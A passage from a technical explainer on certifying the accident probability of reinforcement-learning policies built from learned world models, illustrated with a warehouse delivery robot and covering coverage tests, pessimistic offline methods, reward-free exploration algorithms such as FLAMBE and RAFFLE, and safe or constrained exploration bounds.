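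Li and colleagues found a more reassuring property. They prove that several pessimistic methods, including MOReL, learn policies that rarely leave the states in the data distribution, provided the methods are pessimistic enough and the data cover the best policy. The quantity they bound is

(1−γ) Σₜ γ^t · Pr(the run has left the data by step t)

which equals E[γ^T] if T is the time of the first exit. Their result gives only the order of magnitude, so a verifier still has to estimate the exit probability of the particular policy.

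### Deciding which pairs are covered

When the features are known, the verifier can compute the covered region from the elliptical width. The region includes the half-dry, half-wet patch but not ice. The argument only requires accurate expected values for the functions computed along the way, not a bound on total variation distance, which the linear theory doesn't provide.

With learned features, the verifier can't compute the region in Lemma 6, because that region depends on the true φ. If the fitted features represent the patch as dry floor, a region based on them includes the patch, and the run never halts there.

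Ensembles have the same weakness. In the corridor where the behaviour policy never turned left, four networks trained on the same recordings may all predict a clear passage where there is a stairwell, so their disagreement is close to zero. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports that ensemble disagreement can stay small even when a model's predictions differ from what the robot observes. The paper's method compares predictions with observations while the robot is running and makes the robot more cautious when they differ. This can protect a robot in use, but it gives no evidence about a policy before its first run.

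Some detectors have a statistical guarantee, but it concerns false alarms. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats unfamiliar predictions as failures, much as methods with a halting state do. It measures disagreement within an ensemble and sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to achieve a chosen error rate. The detector is guaranteed to recognise a familiar transition as familiar with, say, 95% probability. A detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy this guarantee. The held-out data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so they can't show how many of those the detector misses.

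Seo and colleagues also show why a detector must check the state and action before the model makes its prediction. They trained a model on images of a simulated car, with no recordings of the car entering one of the forbidden areas. When they simulated the car driving into that area, the model predicted that it would be in a safe place elsewhere. Because this predicted state looked familiar, a detector that checked only predicted states would have missed the problem.

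Mistaking uncovered states for covered ones makes a policy look safer than it is. If a detector marks ice as covered and the model predicts no collisions there, the verifier leaves out the 2% risk of exiting the covered region and reports a limit of 1.5% instead of 3.5%.

### Narrowing the uncovered part

Halting counts every exit as an accident, which may be far too pessimistic. Lowering the 2% requires some data from the uncovered region or an assumption about it.

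Statistical model checking estimates a system's transition probabilities from samples and guarantees the result with a stated confidence. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) divides the permitted failure probability among the relevant transitions, so each has its own confidence interval. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) improves such methods by using knowledge of the system's structure and better concentration inequalities.

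For a pair with no samples, the interval for the collision probability runs from 0 to 1, and its worst case is the same as halting. With two collisions in ten icy transitions, Hoeffding's inequality gave an error of up to 0.49, which only lowers the upper limit on the collision rate on ice to 69%. Covering a million pairs at once instead of three would make an interval with the same number of samples less than twice as wide. The main difficulty is that most of those pairs would have no samples.

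Smoothness is an assumption that can give useful limits without any samples. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study one-step decisions in which the behaviour policy never took some of the target policy's actions. They assume that the expected outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between two situations. The highest possible collision rate at an uncovered state x is then

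min over covered states x' of [ rate(x') + L · distance(x, x') ]

This is partial identification, which gives a range for a quantity that the data can't determine exactly. Khan and colleagues prove that uncovered states never tighten each other's limits, so comparing each one with the covered states is enough.

For example, we can treat wet floor as ice of zero thickness, with a collision rate of 5%. If the rate rises by at most 20 percentage points per millimetre, it is at most 25% on ice one millimetre thick. The table shows how this affects the robot's bound if the robot crosses the ice in one step, ignoring the small chance of a later collision.

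| Treatment of ice | Highest collision rate on ice | Contribution of ice | Bound for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting state | 100% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Interval from ten transitions | 69% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Smoothness assumption | 25% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

If the robot spent three steps on the ice, the interval would allow a 97% chance of a collision, hardly better than halting. The smoothness assumption gives the lowest bound but is the easiest to doubt, because a thin layer of ice can be as slippery as a thick one.

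Data can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough where there are no data. Khan and colleagues tested their method on a yeast dataset with eight covariates. With L = 1 and 3,000 or more samples, the intervals never contained the true value, because outcomes changed faster than L = 1 allows even in the covered region. With L = 5 and 10,000 samples, the intervals contained the true value, within a tolerance of 0.01, in 98% of trials. But L = 5 allows a difference of 0.2 in one covariate to change the expected outcome by 1, its whole range.

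The paper also proves that learning these limits is slow. With eight covariates, halving the typical error takes about a thousand times as much data. The paper leaves constructing confidence intervals to future work, so a verifier can't yet attach a confidence level to such a bound.

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses a different assumption, also for one-step decisions. A robot may never have turned left in a crowded corridor, but it may have turned left at other times when the situation a minute earlier looked the same. DOLCE reweights the data using those earlier situations. Its estimate is unbiased if, for a given earlier situation and action, the reward model's error doesn't depend on the current situation. This condition fails if crowding makes left turns dangerous in a way the reward model doesn't capture, and that danger may be why the behaviour policy avoided them.

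Engineers can also change the policy so that the robot switches to the behaviour policy whenever the target policy is about to take an uncovered action. If all the exits were left turns in the corridor, and the recordings showed that the behaviour policy has an accident in at most 5% of runs from there, the exits would add 0.1% to the bound instead of 2%. The bound would then be 1.6%, but it would apply to the combined policy, and only if the robot uses the same coverage test as the verifier. Switching helps less on ice, because the robot can reach ice by accident and the behaviour policy has only ten recorded transitions there.

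MOReL has a related guarantee that, with enough data, its policy is at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy. This holds because the behaviour policy never leaves the known region. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the behaviour policy's smallest nonzero state-action occupancy. If that occupancy is one in a million, the guarantee requires on the order of a trillion runs.

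### Certificates for one policy at a time

In a world model, an encoder maps each state to a simpler latent state, and the model predicts how the latent state changes. The abstraction error is the difference between these predictions and what the real system does. A certificate usually bounds the average of this error under one policy's distribution of states and actions, so, like the maximum likelihood guarantee, it provides little assurance for a policy with a different distribution.

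*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a less obvious problem, in which the encoder merges states that behave alike only under the old policy. In a robot version of the example, the encoder gives junctions A and B the same latent state. The robot reaches A in 99% of runs and B in 1%. The behaviour policy almost always goes straight on, which has the same result at both junctions. Turning left gives a reward of 2 at A and −200 at B. If the few recorded left turns all happened at A, the model predicts a gain of 2 from always turning left, but the true average is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02. A coverage test based on latent states would also miss the problem, because the data include left turns at the merged junction.

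One remedy is to keep each new policy close to the one that produced the data. The ratio of the two policies' probabilities for any action must lie between 2−C and C, for some C between 1 and 2, and the new policy can't take actions that the old one never took. If the model's average errors on the old policy's data are small, the model provably remains accurate for new policies within these limits.

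This restriction also bounds the exit probability without a model. Over H steps, no event can be more than C^H times as likely under the new policy as under the behaviour policy. With C = 1.01 and 100 steps, that factor is 2.7, so if the behaviour policy leaves the region in 0.1% of runs, the new policy leaves it in at most 0.27%. With C = 1.1, the factor is about 13,800, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

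Delgrange argues in the 2026 paper on foundation world models that current estimates of abstraction error are often static because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored system. Delgrange proposes updating certificates as the policy changes and limiting how far ahead the model may plan where its error is uncertain. A verifier would mark the rarely visited warehouse shortcut as uncertified, even if the model predicted it was safe. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that existing methods of this kind don't yet use the learned model to choose actions.

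### Assumptions to state with the verdict

A verifier who reports that the robot's collision probability is at most 3.5% should state these assumptions alongside the figure:

1. **Coverage.** Every pair treated as covered really is covered. This can follow from known features that make the transition law linear, but not from low ensemble disagreement.
2. **Model error.** The 1% allowance holds for the policy under review, with a stated confidence. It usually depends on realizability or linearity, which the recordings can't fully confirm.
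3. **Starting states.** Real runs start as they do in the model. If 3% of them start at a side dock that the model leaves out, the limit rises to 6.5%.
4. **Policy and run length.** The robot uses exactly the policy that the verifier checked, including any switch to the behaviour policy, and each run lasts at most 100 steps. Longer runs allow more exits and more model error.
5. **Simulation.** The verifier has simulated enough runs. With 10,000 of them, the estimated 2.5% for collisions and exits has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, which the limit must also allow for.
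6. **An unchanged system.** The warehouse still behaves as it did during recording. If forklifts start using the main corridor, a region that was covered in the old data may no longer be safe, and the halted model will not predict any extra exits.

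## Collecting data so that the model holds for every policy

A verifier with a fixed dataset has to allow for whatever might happen outside the covered region. Someone who can still run the robot can instead send it to the poorly covered places and refit the model. Theorists call this reward-free exploration when the learner collects data without knowing which reward or safety requirement it will have to evaluate later.

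Agarwal and colleagues aim for a model whose average one-step error is small under every policy:

E_π[ TV( P̂(·|s_h,a_h), P(·|s_h,a_h) ) ] ≤ ε for every policy π and every step h

The simulation lemma then implies that, for any policy, the model's predicted accident probability over H steps is off by at most Hε. The verifier doesn't need a coverage coefficient, because this bound holds for the target policy even if nobody has designed it yet.

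The guarantee also limits the error at each state-action pair. If some policy reaches a pair at step h with probability q, the total variation distance there is at most ε/q. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.02 for a pair that some policy reaches in half of its runs. For a pair that no policy reaches in more than 1% of runs, the limit is at least 1, so the model could be completely wrong there.

### FLAMBE: fit, plan, collect, refit

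FLAMBE, the algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues propose, starts with a policy that chooses every action at random. It then repeats four steps:

1. For each step h, run the current exploration policy up to step h, take a random action and record the transition. Do this n times.
2. Refit φ̂ and μ̂ by maximum likelihood on all the data so far.
3. In the fitted model, find a set of policies that together reach every feature direction that any policy can reach often enough to matter.
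4. For the next round, pick one of these policies at random for each run and follow it with random actions.

The planning in the third step doesn't use the robot. The planner keeps a d × d matrix Σ, which starts as the identity. It finds the policy with the highest value of

E_π[ φ̂ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̂ ]

in the fitted model, adds that policy's second-moment matrix to Σ, and repeats. It stops when the highest value is at most a threshold β.

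Suppose the delivery robot can stay on dry floor, wet floor or ice. At first, φ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂ is 1 on every surface. Adding a policy that stays on dry floor lowers the value there to 1/2, so the planner next chooses wet floor or ice. After k policies on each surface, all three values are 1/(1+k). With β = 0.1, the planner stops after nine policies on each, or 27 in total. The robot then collects a third of its data on ice, compared with 0.1% in the original recordings.

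The planner always stops, because each policy it adds multiplies the determinant of Σ by at least 1+β. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so after T policies the determinant is at most (1 + T/d)^d. Therefore

(1+β)^T ≤ (1 + T/d)^d

The left-hand side grows exponentially in T and the right-hand side only polynomially. With d = 3 and β = 0.1, T can't exceed 115, however many states the system has.

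### Each round explores or certifies

A similar argument, which Agarwal and colleagues call "explore-or-terminate", applies to the real system. Let Σ now be the sum of the second-moment matrices of the true features under all the exploration policies so far. There are two possibilities:

- Some policy often reaches directions where φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is large. The next exploration policy then also reaches such directions, and its data increase the determinant of Σ. This can happen only a limited number of times.
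- No policy often reaches such directions. The model's accuracy on the exploration data then carries over to every policy, by the one-step-back argument.

FLAMBE can't compute φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, because the true features are unknown and it can't rely on the learned ones. Instead, it plans one step earlier. In the fitted model, the expected value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ at the next step, under a random action, is linear in the current learned features. Exploration policies that cover all the learned directions at one step therefore also come close to maximising φᵀΣ⁻¹φ at the next.

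If the fitted model is wrong about where those policies go, the real runs reach poorly covered directions at some earlier step, which also counts as exploration.

The certificate exists only in the proof. FLAMBE runs for a preset number of rounds and returns its latest model, without indicating whether it has reached the second case.

### One reward or all of them

Agarwal and colleagues prove that FLAMBE reaches its goal after a number of runs of order

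d⁷ · A⁹ · H²² / ε¹⁰

where A is the number of actions. The full bound also contains log(N/δ) for N candidate models, and other logarithms. With three features, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 6 × 10⁴⁰ runs. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm may need far fewer runs on a particular system, but nobody could collect enough data to rely on the theorem. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 1,024. An ε of 0.1 is also too large for a verifier, because over ten steps it allows the predicted accident probability to be off by 1.

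If all the candidate features are probabilities over hidden modes, a simpler planner works and the bound becomes d⁵A⁵H¹¹/ε³, where d is the number of modes. For the same numbers this is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹.

REP-UCB, by Uehara and colleagues, solves an easier problem, which is to find a good policy for one known reward. In each round it runs its current policy for a random length of time, takes two random actions and adds both transitions to the data. It then refits the model and plans as REP-LCB does, except that it adds the learned width to the reward as a bonus instead of subtracting it. The bound is of order

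d⁴ · A² / ( (1−γ)⁵ ε² )

With γ = 0.9 (an effective horizon of 10), this is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ runs. REP-UCB needs fewer runs partly because it combines data from all time steps, while FLAMBE fits a separate model for each step.

The smaller number comes with a narrower guarantee, because REP-UCB explores a place only while the reward there, plus the bonus, could still make a visit worthwhile. If the reward counts deliveries and no orders come from the icy loading bay, the learner may explore the bay poorly and still find an excellent delivery policy. A verifier then has no guarantee that the learned model is accurate for a different policy that crosses the ice.

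A verifier could instead use accidents as the reward, so that REP-UCB would search for the most dangerous policy. If the policy it returned had an accident in only 1% of runs, no policy could have one in more than 1% + ε of runs. The drawback is that the search would involve deliberately trying to crash the robot.

### Later bounds for reward-free exploration

RAFFLE achieves the broader guarantee with fewer samples than REP-UCB needs. In *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) drop the external reward and have the algorithm plan to maximize the width alone. For each policy, the model's average error is at most a constant times the sum of the width's total along simulated runs and a term that shrinks with more data. RAFFLE runs the policy with the largest total, so it collects data where the model could be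 most wrong.

RAFFLE stops once the same total is small enough for the worst policy. The model's values are then within about ε of the true ones for every policy and every reward that adds up to at most 1 over a run. An accident probability is such a value, so the verifier doesn't have to multiply ε by H. Unlike FLAMBE's certificate, RAFFLE's is a number that the algorithm computes, although it still depends on realizability and on constants from the proof.

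| Method | What the guarantee covers | Order of the bound | Runs in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE | The model, under every policy | d⁷A⁹H²²/ε¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| REP-UCB | A good policy for one reward | d⁴A²/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| RAFFLE | The model, under every policy | H³d²A(d²+A)/ε² | 4.7 × 10⁷ |
| Lower bound | A good policy for any reward | HdA/ε² | 1.2 × 10⁴ |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise RAFFLE's figure to 4.7 billion.

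Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. In the example, it is about 3,900 times smaller than RAFFLE's upper bound, so there may be room for improvement. The lower bound includes the number of actions because a learner that doesn't know the features has to try every action. If the features are known, trying d actions whose features point in different directions can be enough.

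Cheng and colleagues conclude that learning is strictly harder with unknown features, because an earlier upper bound for known features, d³H⁴/ε², doesn't depend on A. The lower bound exceeds that upper bound only if A is greater than d²H³, which is 9,000 in the example. With four actions, the two results don't show that unknown features make learning harder.

Low rank still greatly reduces the data needed compared with a full table of transition probabilities. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives a bound for tables that grows with the square of the number of states, and proves a tight lower bound. The bounds for low-rank models don't contain the number of states.

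They do treat each maximum likelihood fit as a single operation. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) points out that efficient algorithms for low-rank systems rely on optimisation steps that seem much more complex than those for block systems, in which each state reveals its hidden mode.

### Places that no policy can reach

Exploration can't produce data about a place the robot can't reach. As long as the system stays the same, this doesn't affect the guarantee, because no policy can go there. For example, if a cold store behind a locked door has an icy floor, the model can be wrong about that floor and still be accurate under every policy.

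If somebody unlocks the door, the guarantee no longer applies. Policies can now enter the cold store, and the model's predictions there come from whichever candidate best fit the rest of the warehouse. A new action has the same effect. For example, a robot that gains a faster driving mode can skid at high speed, which was impossible during exploration.

Places that are hard to reach cause problems even when the system doesn't change. If no policy can get the robot onto ice in more than 1% of runs, ice adds at most 0.01 to the planner's objective at any step, and with β = 0.1 the planner can stop without ever trying to reach it. If the requirement is at most one accident in a thousand runs, those icy runs could determine whether the robot meets it, so ε has to be well below 0.001.

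Cheng and colleagues face the same limit when they use RAFFLE's model to recover the true features, which engineers could reuse in similar systems. Recovering them needs no further runs, but it requires a single policy that reaches every state with at least some minimum probability, and the error bound scales inversely with that minimum.

### Exploring within a safety limit

All these algorithms take random actions and deliberately visit unfamiliar places. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) point out in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* that a learner that knows nothing about the system can't avoid accidents while exploring this way. Their framework, SWEET, therefore starts from a baseline policy that engineers already know to be safe.

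Suppose the limit is an accident in 5% of runs, and the baseline policy has one in 2%. The margin κ is 3 percentage points. In the version for low-rank models, SWEET takes a random action with probability κ/6, or 0.5%, at each of two steps in every run. This adds at most 1 point to the accident probability. At first, SWEET runs only the baseline with these random actions. Once the model is accurate enough for the baseline, SWEET considers every policy whose predicted accident probability, plus a bound on the model's error, is at most 4%, and runs the one with the largest error bound. With high probability, every policy it runs stays within the 5% limit.

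The final model is also accurate for policies that are too dangerous to run, because SWEET can learn about them through mixtures. Suppose a policy crashes in every run. A mixture that follows it in 1% of runs and the baseline in 99% has an accident probability of 2.98%, which is within the limit. The mixture's error bound is at least 1% of the dangerous policy's bound, so making the mixture's bound small enough also makes the dangerous policy's bound small.

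"Safe" here means that each policy's accident probability stays within a limit, so Huang and colleagues' promise of zero constraint violation still allows accidents. A thousand exploration runs at the limit would include 50 accidents on average, and some of the policies may be mixtures that crash the robot on purpose.

The title's claim about sample complexity holds for the number of features, actions and steps, but the bound also contains the safety margins:

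H³d⁴A² / (κ²Δ²U²) + H³d⁴A² / κ⁴

Here Δ is the gap between the safety limit and the accident probability of the safest policy, and U is an accuracy target that shrinks as ε and the margins shrink. Without the safety limit, the formula gives 1.3 × 10⁸ runs for the numbers in the table. With it, if the safest policy never has an accident and later requirements leave a margin of at least 5 points, U is 0.001 and the bound rises to about 6 × 10¹⁷ runs, more than four billion times as many.

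*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) measures safety during reward-free exploration at every step instead of averaging over runs. It adds up how far the agent exceeds a safety limit at each step, so a safe step can't make up for an unsafe one. The algorithm keeps this total small but still allows some unsafe steps.

### Constraints on the total over many rounds

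Two papers from 2026 study learners that must find a good policy for a low-rank system while respecting a constraint. For the robot, the constraint could be that at least 95% of runs end without an accident.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways to add up violations over K rounds. Soft violation lets good rounds offset bad ones, while hard violation counts only the shortfalls. Suppose the rule requires a 95% success rate, and the learner alternates between a policy that succeeds in every run and one that succeeds in 90%. After 10,000 rounds, the soft violation is zero, although half of the learner's policies broke the rule, and the hard violation is 250.

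For hard violation, the algorithm computes a certificate for a policy by taking its success probability in the fitted model and subtracting the total width along the simulated run and an allowance for statistical error. With high probability, this certificate is no higher than the true success probability for any policy the algorithm checks. In each round, the algorithm tries policies that put more and more weight on safety and returns the first one with a certificate of at least 95%.

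A verifier has to be careful about which policies these certificates cover:

- If no policy passes before the weight on safety reaches a cap, the algorithm returns the last one it tried, without a valid certificate. This may be common early on, when the widths are large.
- A certificate covers the policy that the algorithm returns, but not the version with random actions that the robot runs to learn the features.

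The total hard violation of the returned policies grows like √K, where K is the number of rounds. If the constants were 1, the total over 10,000 rounds could be 100, which would allow 2,000 policies that each fall 5 percentage points short, or about 105 that crash every time. Zhou and colleagues state that their bounds don't imply safety in each episode during learning. When they include the learner's random actions in the total, the best rate they obtain for hard violation is K^(7/8).

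*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* learns features that predict expected values instead of fitting transition probabilities. Its bounds on lost reward and soft violation grow like K^(3/4), compared with √K for the best methods with known features. Nobody has proved a lower bound that would show whether this gap is necessary. For each policy it deploys, the method also makes 2H data-gathering runs, and the bounds exclude any lost reward or violation in those runs. With ten steps per run (H = 10), the bounds leave out 20 of every 21 runs.

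The paper tests a simplified version of the method, which its theorem doesn't cover, on a simulated lock that opens only after the right sequence of actions. A wrong action can end the run in failure. With a sequence of six, the method came close to the maximum reward of 1 and met the safety constraint. Its best reward averaged 0.69 with a sequence of eight and 0.02 with twelve. Random choices among three actions find a sequence of six about once in 729 attempts and a sequence of twelve about once in 531,000, so exploration can fail in practice even when a theorem guarantees success with enough data.

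### Adding old recordings to new runs

An engineer who can collect new data usually also has old recordings, perhaps from a different warehouse. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) analyzes when such recordings help. The only unknowns in a linear mixture model are its d weights. These may differ between the old and new systems by a distance of up to Δ, which the learner must know.

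The algorithm makes two estimates, one from the new runs alone and one from all the data. Each comes with a region that contains the true weights with high probability, and the algorithm plans using only weights in both regions. If the recordings are sparse or Δ is large, the second region is wide and rules out few weights that the first does not. The learner then does no worse, in order of magnitude, than if it had ignored the recordings.

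Over K new runs, a learner without recordings loses a total reward of order √K compared with the best policy. Let M be the number of recorded runs and τ the amount of information each one provides, on average, about the worst-covered direction. The recordings improve on √K if, roughly,

τ ≥ H³K/M and Δ ≤ τB / ( H^(7/2) · √(dK) )

where B is a limit on the length of the weight vector, and the improvement needs K to appear with a slightly higher power in both conditions. With 1,000 new runs of ten steps, three weights and B = τ = 1, the first condition asks for a million recorded runs. The second requires the old and new weights to agree to within about 6 millionths. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, but when coverage is good Zhang and Sinclair prove a lower bound that nearly matches in its dependence on d, K, M and Δ.

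Partial coverage isn't enough here. Recordings that cover the best policy for the old warehouse may be of little use in the new one, where a different policy may be best. Even when the recordings help, the guarantee is about the reward lost during learning. A learner can lose little reward without finding out what happens on routes it has no reason to take, so a verifier who wants to judge a policy on those routes still needs data from them.
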